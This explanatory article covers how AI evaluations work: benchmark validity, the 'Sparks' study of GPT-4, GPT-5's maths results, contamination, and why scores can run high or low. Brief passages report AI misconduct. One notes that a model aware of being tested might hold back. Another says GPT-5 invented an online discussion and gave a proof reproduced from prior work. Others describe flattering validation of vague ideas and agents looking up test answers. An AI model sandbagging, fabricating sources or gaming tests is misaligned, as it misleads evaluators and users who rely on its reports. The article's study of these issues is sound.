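# Qualitative evaluation of AI on open-ended and interactive tasks, compared with benchmark scores

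## What do benchmarks, open-ended tasks and interactive tasks each measure?

AI evaluation means giving an AI model tasks and judging how well it does them. Developers use the results to decide which changes to keep, and buyers use them to choose between products. Regulators rely on them too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). Most of the models being evaluated are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and which people now use for tasks ranging from homework to operating software on their behalf.

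Evaluators usually compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Anyone can run two models on the same tasks and compare their totals. Some evaluators instead give a model an open-ended task with no answer key, such as writing a market report, or an interactive task, such as running a small shop, and then read through what it did. The two approaches sometimes give conflicting results, so it helps to know what each one measures before deciding which to believe.

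### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems from OpenAI, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). People wrote the problems, and 1,000 of them are set aside as the test. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Four times 24 makes 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 gives each person 6. Every problem takes two to eight such steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. A program scores a model by comparing the model's final number with the recorded answer.

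*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K to show that a benchmark has a phenomenon, a task and a metric, which together support a claim. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is answering word problems with a short reply. The metric is exact match, the share of replies identical to the reference answer. The claim is a conclusion someone draws from the score, such as that one model reasons better than another. Builders settle the phenomenon, task and metric once, but people keep making new claims in papers, product launches and newspapers.

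GSM8K answers are scored by exact match on the final number, so a model can get credit for faulty reasoning, which Cobbe and colleagues observed in some solutions. A model can also reason correctly but lose credit for an arithmetic mistake. Cobbe and colleagues addressed this by giving their models a calculator, but Bean and colleagues would prefer to build the fix into the benchmark, since otherwise scores depend partly on each tester's setup. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they question using its results to make claims about logical reasoning.

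A fixed test lets two laboratories independently run the same 1,000 problems under the same conditions and compare their scores, at little cost. Salaudeen and colleagues also point to evidence that new training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new practical tasks as well.

### Construct, ecological and external validity

Mathematical reasoning is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the term through a comparison with height, which can be. A tester can only choose tasks that should depend on the construct, and construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. One way to check this is to compare scores across tests. Scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together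 more closely than scores on a mathematics test and a test of something else. Consistent scores are not enough to show construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give perfectly repeatable results while covering too little of the ability.

Whether a test is valid depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a model that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that the model can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, and another that it has reached expert human level in mathematical reasoning. The first conclusion stays close to the evidence, but the second goes well beyond it, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems reveal little about. NIST, the US standards agency, lists this kind of mismatch between claim and measurement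 among the open questions of AI testing.

Ecological validity is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble those in which people use the ability. The term comes from psychology, where it first had a narrower technical meaning. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers now use it without defining it. A test's material, task and setting can each resemble real use to a different degree. External validity, which many writers treat as the same thing, is whether a result carries over to other people, tasks and situations. A tester can judge resemblance by inspecting the test, but needs a second measurement somewhere else to find out whether a result carries over.

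A test can have one kind of validity and lack another. A medical licensing exam, for example, summarizes each case in a tidy paragraph and offers a few possible answers. A model that does well probably knows a good deal of medicine, so the exam has reasonable construct validity as a test of medical knowledge. Its ecological validity is poor, because real patients don't come with a written summary and a list of possible answers. On external validity, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports that Alaa and colleagues (2025) found that high scores on such exams did not predict performance on real clinical records. A study that placed a model in a working clinic for a week and asked patients whether they liked it would have high ecological validity. But it would have low construct validity as a test of diagnostic skill, because the ratings would reflect the model's manner as much as its diagnoses.

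Benchmark scores have also been weak predictors of interactive performance outside medicine. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on audio models in which none of 20 existing datasets correlated strongly with performance in live interaction.

### What 445 benchmarks have in common

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully benchmark builders attend to validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, an AI model, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers picked the final 445 by hand and answered a long list of questions about each.

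| Feature | Benchmarks that use it at all | Benchmarks that use nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% | not given |
| Artificial tasks that the builders constructed | 40.7% | 28.5% |
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| AI graders (a model scores another model's work) | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | does not apply |
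| Evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% | does not apply |

Few of these benchmarks ask a model to do a whole piece of real work, and most score at least part of the model's output by looking for an exact answer. The 16% figure for statistical testing means that many papers give readers no way to tell whether the reported differences between models are noise. *EvalSafetyGap* stresses that the figure does not mean the differences are noise.

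Some of the review's figures depend on judgments that reviewers often disagreed about. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average. Corrected for chance, that is 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce, which the review classes as moderate inter-rater agreement. They agreed 95% of the time on whether a task looked, on its face, like a plausible test of the ability. On ecological validity, or whether a person would really use a model in this way, they agreed only 31.7% of the time (0.146 after correction), the lowest raw agreement of any question. The share of benchmarks with complete real-world tasks is therefore quite uncertain. The disagreement is also a problem for anyone who wants more realistic tests, because experts with the same written instructions often disagreed about which tests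 are realistic.

The review reports that 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Its appendix lists 23 entries for an actual comparison of results and 119 for benchmarks that the reviewers considered already realistic. Direct checks of external validity were therefore much rarer than the 31.2% figure suggests.

The sample stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which may matter a great deal in practice. It therefore describes academic habits better than how the largest developers test their models today.

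### Open-ended, interactive and qualitative

An open-ended task has many acceptable results and no single reference answer. Evaluators usually turn to such tasks because much useful work has no right answer, so exact matching can't score it. In an interactive task, what the model does affects what it encounters next. In qualitative evaluation, the evaluator reads, describes and interprets the model's work instead of only counting correct answers. Well-known trials often combine open-ended tasks, interaction and qualitative evaluation, which makes the three easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

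A task can be open-ended without being interactive, such as writing an essay in a single reply. Such a task can also be scored quantitatively. A tester can have an AI grader mark a thousand essays from 1 to 10 against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and publish the average. Ziems and colleagues class AI graders under qualitative evaluation. A grader's written comments may well belong there, but an average mark on its own leaves nothing to interpret.

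Booking a flight through a customer service conversation is an interactive task but not an open-ended one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another serves as the agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. The conversation can go many ways, but a program can score the booking by checking whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, so nobody has to read what the agent wrote. This check is quick and objective, but it is sometimes wrong. On one flight-booking problem in the successor benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the fixed rule scored it as a failure.

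Qualitative evaluation also works on closed questions. For example, someone can read a model's worked solutions to GSM8K problems and sort its mistakes into types. Bean and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators did not do this, and that researchers who later did used the results to improve models.

According to Anthropic, grading answers with a program is fast and cheap, but the program rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. AI graders can grade free text, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human judgments. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow, expensive and hard to find in large numbers.

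### From evidence to judgement

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, offer a compact way to state what interaction changes. They treat an evaluation as a mapping,

E: X → Y

where X is the evidence the evaluator accepts, Y is the set of possible judgements (a score, a ranking, a written diagnosis) and E is the procedure that leads from one to the other. For GSM8K, X contains final answers, E compares them with the key, and Y is right or wrong. In an interactive evaluation X contains whole trajectories: what the model saw, what it did, how tools or people responded, what changed as a result and what it all cost. Evaluators usually get this from the transcript, also called a log, which is the full record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs.

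Two coding agents might both repair a fault well enough to pass the tests, even though one tracked down the cause and recovered from a failed attempt, while the other left a fragile patch that no colleague could review. If the evidence X holds only the test result, no refinement of E can distinguish them. Many interactive benchmarks have the opposite problem, because they collect trajectories but score little more than the ending. Xuan and colleagues mapped a selection of these benchmarks and found that most focused on task success, while few judged whether a system recovers from errors or copes with disruption. In this account, an evaluation is interactive only if the trajectory itself counts towards the judgement, so using an interactive task is not enough.

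A conversation with several turns is interactive only if something outside the model reacts to its replies. Suppose a tester writes five messages in advance, first requesting a plan for a weekend in Rome, then a cheaper version, then mentioning that one of the travellers uses a wheelchair, and so on. A good assistant might begin by asking who is travelling, but it would get no answer because the second message is sent regardless. The model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, so a poor first plan can still spoil a later one. Such a test can show whether a model keeps track of a long conversation, but not whether it finds out what it needs to know or notices from the user's reaction that it has misunderstood. Testers can observe both if a person or a second model plays the traveller.

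For similar reasons, Xuan and colleagues exclude a model's private reasoning, however long, and tool calls that amount to hidden computation. But a brief task can qualify if the result of a single tool call changes what the agent faces next.

This position paper offers a vocabulary and a survey of the field, but no experiment showing that evaluations designed this way predict anything better. It also keeps a large role for fixed tests. It argues that comparability and repeatability remain essential, and that the extra resources interaction requires should be spent only where interaction is part of the ability being tested.

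Interaction also makes it harder to tell how much a score reflects the model and how much it reflects the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A weak scaffold can make a strong model look poor. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance, and it matters even in simple tests. Cobbe and colleagues got 20.6% on GSM8K from a small model that wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when they trained the same base model to give the answer directly.

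### Five levels of evaluation

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges evaluations along a gradient, from cheap automatic tests to slow ones that need a lot of human labour. It identifies five levels so far.

| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | MMLU: multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | People rarely put multiple-choice questions to a model |
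| Open-ended chat | WildBench: requests from real users of chatbots | Covers one exchange or a few short ones |
| Agent benchmark, outcome only | SWE-bench: real software faults to repair, with automatic tests as the check | Records whether the agent succeeded and ignores how |
| Agent benchmark with log analysis | Time Horizon, from the research group METR: software tasks of varying length, with a study of transcripts | Keeps to predefined tasks in a sealed-off environment |
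| Open-world evaluation | Building an iOS app and getting it into Apple's App Store | Hard to repeat or standardise |

In an open-world evaluation, evaluators give an agent a long, real-world task once or a few times and assess its work mainly by qualitative analysis. Kapoor and colleagues look for five features: a live setting, work that would take a person days or weeks, very few tasks, permission for humans to help with incidental obstacles, and close reading of the logs. No single feature determines whether an evaluation qualifies. Kapoor and colleagues include an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, even though the agents worked in a sealed-off environment.

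The boundaries are also loose further down the table. GDPval, OpenAI's set of long tasks from ordinary occupations, is designed for experts to grade by hand, which makes it close to an open-world evaluation. But as Kapoor and colleagues point out, people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version in which an AI model does the grading, and this version behaves like an outcome-only benchmark. Both versions use the same tasks, so in the terms of Xuan and colleagues, they differ only in E.

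A model can notice that it is being tested even in a live setting. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness, and it can change how the model behaves. In the App Store trial, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent about the evaluation. They argue that awareness is mainly a problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave, since an agent that completes a task has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test. This reasoning holds when the agent succeeds, but a failure is harder to interpret because the agent might have held back.

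Neither end of the gradient is better overall. Evaluators at the open-world end get closer to real work and learn more about what an agent can do at its best, but they largely lose the ability to tell which of two agents is better. With only a run or two of each, one agent's results can vary more between runs than the two agents differ from each other.

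## What did the "Sparks" study of GPT-4 do, and what did it show?

In March 2023, 14 researchers at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper about an early version of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI announced that month. They had spent months giving the model open-ended tasks and reading its responses. They concluded that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but according to The Decoder, the team meant a human-level system and called GPT-4 only a first step towards more general systems.

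Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and a limited number of its staff got to use GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, before the public knew about it. The This American Life radio documentary *Greetings, People Of Earth* describes how some of them met every Friday to share their latest experiences, since they had agreed not to discuss the model with outsiders. Some were sceptical at first, including the mathematician Ronen Eldan, who expected GPT-4 to be a good bluffer, like his wife, a psychologist. She once convinced a mathematics professor that she was a mathematician by mentioning the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. Eldan changed his mind about GPT-4 after many mathematical conversations with it.

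### Why the team invented its own tasks

In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview, the study's lead researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, gave several reasons for not relying on benchmarks. One was that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the model might already have been trained on the questions and answers. He gave the example of BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 tests organised by Google researchers. Its builders hid a code in the files that a model should be able to reproduce only if it has trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck took this to mean that GPT-4 had trained on the whole collection. The code alone doesn't prove that GPT-4 trained on all of it, but it makes a high score on BIG-bench hard to trust.

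Bubeck also thought that tests written for people skip abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice website. But interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 started every session with no memory of the last. Much of what the team wanted to test also had no right answer. If a model's film review differs from the one in the dataset, measuring the difference doesn't show which is better.

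"Sparks" tested GPT-4 on tasks that were unlikely to be online already. One was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. The older ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested starting with the book, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, laying the laptop across the eggs, and putting the bottle and the nail on top.

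### The unicorn

Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. GPT-4 could only read and write text, so it had to write code specifying which shapes to draw and where. The result was crude, with an oval for the body, four rectangles for legs, small squares for hooves and a yellow triangle on the head for the horn.

Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere, so the team deleted the lines that drew the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. When they gave the edited code to a new session of GPT-4, which had no record of the first, and asked it to add the horn, it put the horn on the head.

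In *A test of artificial intelligence*, a feature in *Nature*, Eisenstein reports that Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems". Bubeck argued that nobody would have drawn a unicorn in TikZ and put it online, so GPT-4 had nothing to copy. Even if it had memorised such a drawing, the horn's old position would have been wrong because the team had turned the unicorn round. GPT-4 had to find the head among the other shapes and work out where the horn should go and how it should point. Bubeck concluded that it had some concept of a unicorn's anatomy and had reasoned from it.

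### Other successes, and the failures

The paper covered mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, among other fields. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives several examples. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a program that used a person's age, sex, weight, height and blood test results to judge their risk of diabetes. It also wrote a letter as Mahatma Gandhi to his wife, supporting an electron as a candidate for US president.

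Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was most unsettled by a puzzle about what other people know. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box and leaves too. Asked what everyone thinks when John and Mark return, GPT-4 said that John thinks the cat is in the basket, Mark thinks it is in the box, and the cat thinks it is in the box. It also said that the box and the basket think nothing because they aren't sentient. Versions of this puzzle are well known, so it was a weaker test of novelty than the edited unicorn.

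"Sparks" also reported failures. GPT-4 was terrible at noughts and crosses, couldn't solve a Sudoku and often made basic mistakes in arithmetic. It also gave the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, C2 instead of B3.

Bubeck's favourite example of a failure involved planning. He gave GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which comes to 588, and asked which single digit to change to get a different total. If the target were 595, a person would try a few changes and find that turning the 3 into a 4 adds exactly 7. GPT-4 wrote its answer one word at a time without trying the options first, so it named a digit more or less at random. The wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, and it went on to write a justification for that answer.

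### How far does the unicorn support the conclusion?

The repaired unicorn shows that GPT-4 could, at least once, make a sensible change to a drawing it had almost certainly never seen. The edited version is also much better evidence than the original drawing, because the researchers made it themselves and didn't have to guess what was online.

It is less clear how GPT-4 did it. It could have learned from thousands of other drawings in code that a head is usually a smaller shape near one end of a body, and from ordinary text that unicorns have horns on their heads. Combining these would solve the problem. Some people would call that reasoning with a concept and others would call it applying a familiar pattern, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions. A model with a flexible grasp of a unicorn's shape should be able to draw one upside down, while a model that depends on familiar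 patterns should struggle.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting*, ran this test on a public version of GPT-4. They asked for code that drew objects upright, upside down or on their side, without using built-in rotation commands. They also asked for a straight line at the top of the picture that should move with everything else. GPT-4 often moved the line correctly, so it apparently understood the instruction. But it left a house and a penguin untransformed, and its flipped and rotated cakes and unicorns were hard to recognise.

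GPT-4 showed the same weakness on ten other kinds of task. For example, it added two-digit numbers much less accurately in base 9 than in base 10. But on most tasks, the models that Wu and colleagues tested still did better than chance under the unfamiliar rules, and models that did well on the ordinary version tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that the same model can both reason and recite. This fits the unicorn drawing better than pure copying or a fully general ability to reason about shapes.

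Failures need the same scrutiny as successes. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) looks at puzzles in which a model has to continue a pattern of letters using a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 did badly on them, which critics had taken as a sign that it couldn't really reason by analogy. But the puzzles also require counting positions in a list, which GPT-4 was poor at. When it could write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people, so the failure had come from poor counting and had little to do with analogy.

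The paper's examples are good evidence of what GPT-4 could sometimes do, but they don't tell a user much about what to expect from it, because a collection of striking examples looks much the same whether the model succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. In a hypothetical case where 14 researchers each tried 50 tasks and GPT-4 did something remarkable on one in ten, they would have 70 remarkable results, enough for a long paper. The Friday meetings may have made this problem worse, because people naturally bring their most surprising results to such a meeting. The published failures help to correct the picture, but they don't give a success rate either.

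### The ELIZA effect

People readily see understanding in a machine that uses language well. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what the user typed and replying with prepared phrases and open-ended questions. It understood nothing, but some users talked to it as though it were a person. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced after talking with the company's LaMDA model that it was sentient.

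Expertise doesn't remove the ELIZA effect. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the New York Times that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines, including people who work in the field. The risk is greater for some of the Microsoft team's evidence than for the rest. Eldan changed his mind after long conversations with GPT-4, and only he could say how much of the apparent understanding came from the model and how much he read into it. In contrast, anyone can check whether GPT-4 drew the horn on the unicorn's head, though the ELIZA effect can still influence whether they conclude from the drawing that GPT-4 has a mind that knows what a unicorn is.

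### Three critics

Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told *Nature* that the experiments "are not reproducible", because nobody outside knew exactly which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Outsiders could still try the same kinds of task on the public model, and Wu and colleagues got recognisable upright drawings from it. That makes the original results more believable, but it doesn't reproduce them. Asking a newer model for a TikZ unicorn wouldn't help much, because the study made that drawing famous and examples are probably now in training data.

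The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked both the claim and the secrecy. In a blog post, *The Sparks of AGI*, he called the description of GPT-4 as an early AGI "entirely open to interpretation" and asked whether a calculator or Siri would qualify too. This objection is hard to answer. Bubeck and Lee said they chose the title partly because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. But the finding that one model could handle unfamiliar tasks in many fields doesn't depend on whether GPT-4 is called an early AGI.

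Marcus also objected that nobody could test the paper's core claim without access to the training data. Outsiders can avoid much of this problem by writing new tasks, as the Microsoft team had tried to do, but the tasks may not stay new. Marcus passed on a warning from a colleague, Ernie Davis, that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data.

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (August 2023), the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 problems and reached the opposite conclusion from Bubeck. He made up most of the problems and altered others so that the model would be less likely to recognise them. He read GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers, because a model can reach a right answer for a wrong reason. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of the 21, and he called it "utterly incapable of reasoning".

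Arkoudas expected the objection that people make mistakes too. He answered that, unlike the slips a tired person makes and then corrects, GPT-4's errors persisted under repeated questioning and suggested that it lacked basic ideas, such as what it means for one statement to follow from another. But Arkoudas chose his problems, just as the Microsoft team chose theirs, so GPT-4's score of 0 out of 21 is not an estimate of how often it reasons correctly in general. The result does show that GPT-4 could fail badly on problems he considered simple.

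Bubeck and Arkoudas both distrusted benchmarks because of the training data, made up problems, and read the results closely. They disagreed about how to interpret a mix of successes and failures, so more examples of either kind wouldn't have settled the matter. Bubeck treated successes that were hard to explain away as evidence of reasoning, and failures as limitations. Arkoudas wrote that if a person made GPT-4's mistakes, he would conclude that they couldn't reason, even if they also produced many flawless examples. He would suspect memorisation or cheating.

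### GPT-5 and research mathematics

In the 2023 podcast, Bubeck suggested that a better test would be whether a model could prove theorems that people didn't know how to prove. He said GPT-4 couldn't, and that once a model could, there would be no ambiguity. He later moved to OpenAI, and in December 2024 he debated the Yale researcher Tom McCoy on whether the current approach to building language models could resolve major open conjectures (Simons Institute, *Debate*, 2024).

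The following November, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) published *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a set of case studies by scientists who had used the model in their work. The case studies include four new mathematical results, which the human authors checked and described as modest in scope.

Bubeck's own experiment was much more careful than the unicorn test. It concerned gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper had examined how large the steps can be while ensuring that no improvement is bigger than the one before. The answer depends on L, a measure of how quickly the slope can change. The paper's first version proved that steps of up to 1/L are safe and that steps above 1.75/L are not. A later version proved that all steps up to 1.75/L are safe.

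Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the result. After about 17 minutes, it produced a proof for steps of up to 1.5/L, roughly two-thirds of the way to the best possible answer. Bubeck checked the proof and confirmed from the model's reasoning that it hadn't searched the web. The proof also differed from the one in the later version, which makes copying less likely. He reported that this was the first paper he had tried, not one picked from many attempts. He estimated that most experts would have needed a few days to do the same.

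The result can also depend heavily on who is asking. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, and it wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. In a new session, he first gave it an easier version of the problem in flat space, and it solved that and then the original. Lupsasca knew the first reply was wrong because he had already worked out the answer himself, but someone who hadn't might have believed it.

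Checking a proof also doesn't show where it came from. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It gave several faulty arguments and invented an online discussion that supposedly settled the question. Then it produced an elegant and correct proof of half the answer. They proved the other half themselves and thought they had a new theorem, until they learned that the same result had appeared online nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to the published one. Kamar had the same worry about the unicorn, and this time it was justified. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) had predicted that experts would find it hard to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

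The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote a cautious account for the same collection. GPT-5 had once saved him one to three hours by finding the right lemma, but no model had yet made a decisive contribution to his research. When he entered a vague idea, the output tended to say that the idea worked and to fill in details that proved wrong when examined closely.

Gowers's assessment soon went out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the result would merit publication in a top journal even if people had found it without AI. Gowers wrote that no earlier proof by an AI had come close to that standard. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* adds that, after checking the first proof, the company measured how often its models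 solved the same problem with different amounts of computation, which is the kind of information the Microsoft team's examples had lacked.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now hand part of the judging to a program. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, the author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a form a computer can read. A small program at Lean's core then checks that each step follows from what came before. If one doesn't, the proof fails, no matter how convincing the text sounds or who wrote it.

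SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten results that OpenAI released that summer, notes that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, judged whether this batch mattered. He had spent a couple of years of his graduate studies on the area of one of the results, and wrote that he felt the importance of several of the problems "in my bones". Lean can't check whether a theorem is important or whether someone has already published it.

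In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation is as hard as solving a large class of problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three researchers heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish their own milestone result.

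The proof passed Lean's check before people could follow it. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, told him that the text read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Her reaction would have counted heavily against the model if the evidence had been a reader's impression, as it was for much of the 2023 study, but the theorem was proved regardless. Bubeck had imagined almost this situation in the podcast, and wondered whether people really wanted mathematics to give them a proof that nobody could understand.

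These proofs are evidence about the models of 2026, and don't show that Bubeck was right about GPT-4. Evaluators also can't use Lean for most open-ended work. It can't check a film review or a letter in the voice of Gandhi, because nobody can formally define what would make one good. Someone could at least test the stack of eggs by trying to build it.

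## Why can a benchmark score overstate or understate what a model can do?

Most benchmarks check answers less strictly than Lean checks proofs. A coding benchmark typically runs a set of tests on the model's program. A poor program can pass if there are too few tests, and a good one can fail if the tests check for details that don't matter. The score also depends on the model's training data and on the tools and computing power the testers gave the model.

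Many of the best-documented cases involve SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software faults. Its tasks come from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and work on code together. When someone reports a fault, a contributor can write a set of changes, called a patch, and submit it in a pull request. The project's maintainers review the request and either merge the patch into the official code or ask for more work. SWE-bench gives a model the report and the code as it stood before the human fix, and the model writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch must pass tests that failed before the human fix, without breaking tests that already passed. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

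### Why scores can be too high

Benchmark builders have to specify each task precisely and write a program that checks the result. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can just as easily use such a task for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Some platforms, such as Harbor, support both testing and training. Developers who leave the test tasks out of training may still use very similar ones.

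A model trained on tasks that a program can mark gains real skill, but that skill may be narrower than its benchmark score suggests. Developers can easily train a model to fix bugs that a test can detect. Training one to write documentation that a newcomer can follow is harder, because no simple program can mark the result. A high score for fixing bugs is therefore weak evidence that a model can write good documentation, though a programmer's job includes both.

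Test material can also leak into training data, which evaluators call contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed because developers often train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the tasks, the human fixes and the tests, and a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. From a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

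A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task anyway, so remembering it doesn't prove that memory raised the score. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the software had gained this setting in about version 4.1, and added it. Those 31 tasks make up about 6% of the benchmark, enough to change the order of models whose scores are close. Agents with internet access can also look up answers during a test, which evaluators usually discover only by reading transcripts.

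Benchmark builders also remove many of the complications of real work. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its published code and data. Its builders first confirmed by hand that they could reproduce each paper's results, left out code that took 45 minutes or more to run, and asked for only some of each paper's results. These choices make the benchmark fair and affordable. But a scientist who picks up an arbitrary paper doesn't know whether its code still works, so an agent would probably succeed less often on such papers than on CORE-Bench.

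### Why scores can be too low

An agent can fail because of an obstacle that has little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. A common one is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. Suppose a benchmark has 100 shopping tasks, CAPTCHAs block 10 of them, and an agent completes 72 of the other 90. Its score is 72% if the testers count the blocked tasks as failures and 80% if they leave them out. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that testers of web agents have no common rule for handling blocked tasks. Some count them as failures, and others don't report them.

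A score that excludes failures caused by CAPTCHAs is the better measure of whether an agent can work out how to use a shop's website, but anyone who plans to use the agent for shopping should count those failures.

Other obstacles, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, are easier to miss. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that in roughly 40% of failed attempts on three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one such obstacle in its environment. These obstacles may have caused fewer than 40% of the failures, because agents sometimes recover from one and then fail for another reason. Removing an obstacle and rerunning the test gives stronger evidence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing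 missing software packages. The paper also describes models that refused to attempt hacking tasks. The benchmark recorded each refusal as a failure, although a refusal doesn't show that the model lacked the skill.

Small budgets can also lower scores. Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised these limits. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's own set of narrow hacking tasks were solved only when agents had budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On two public software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

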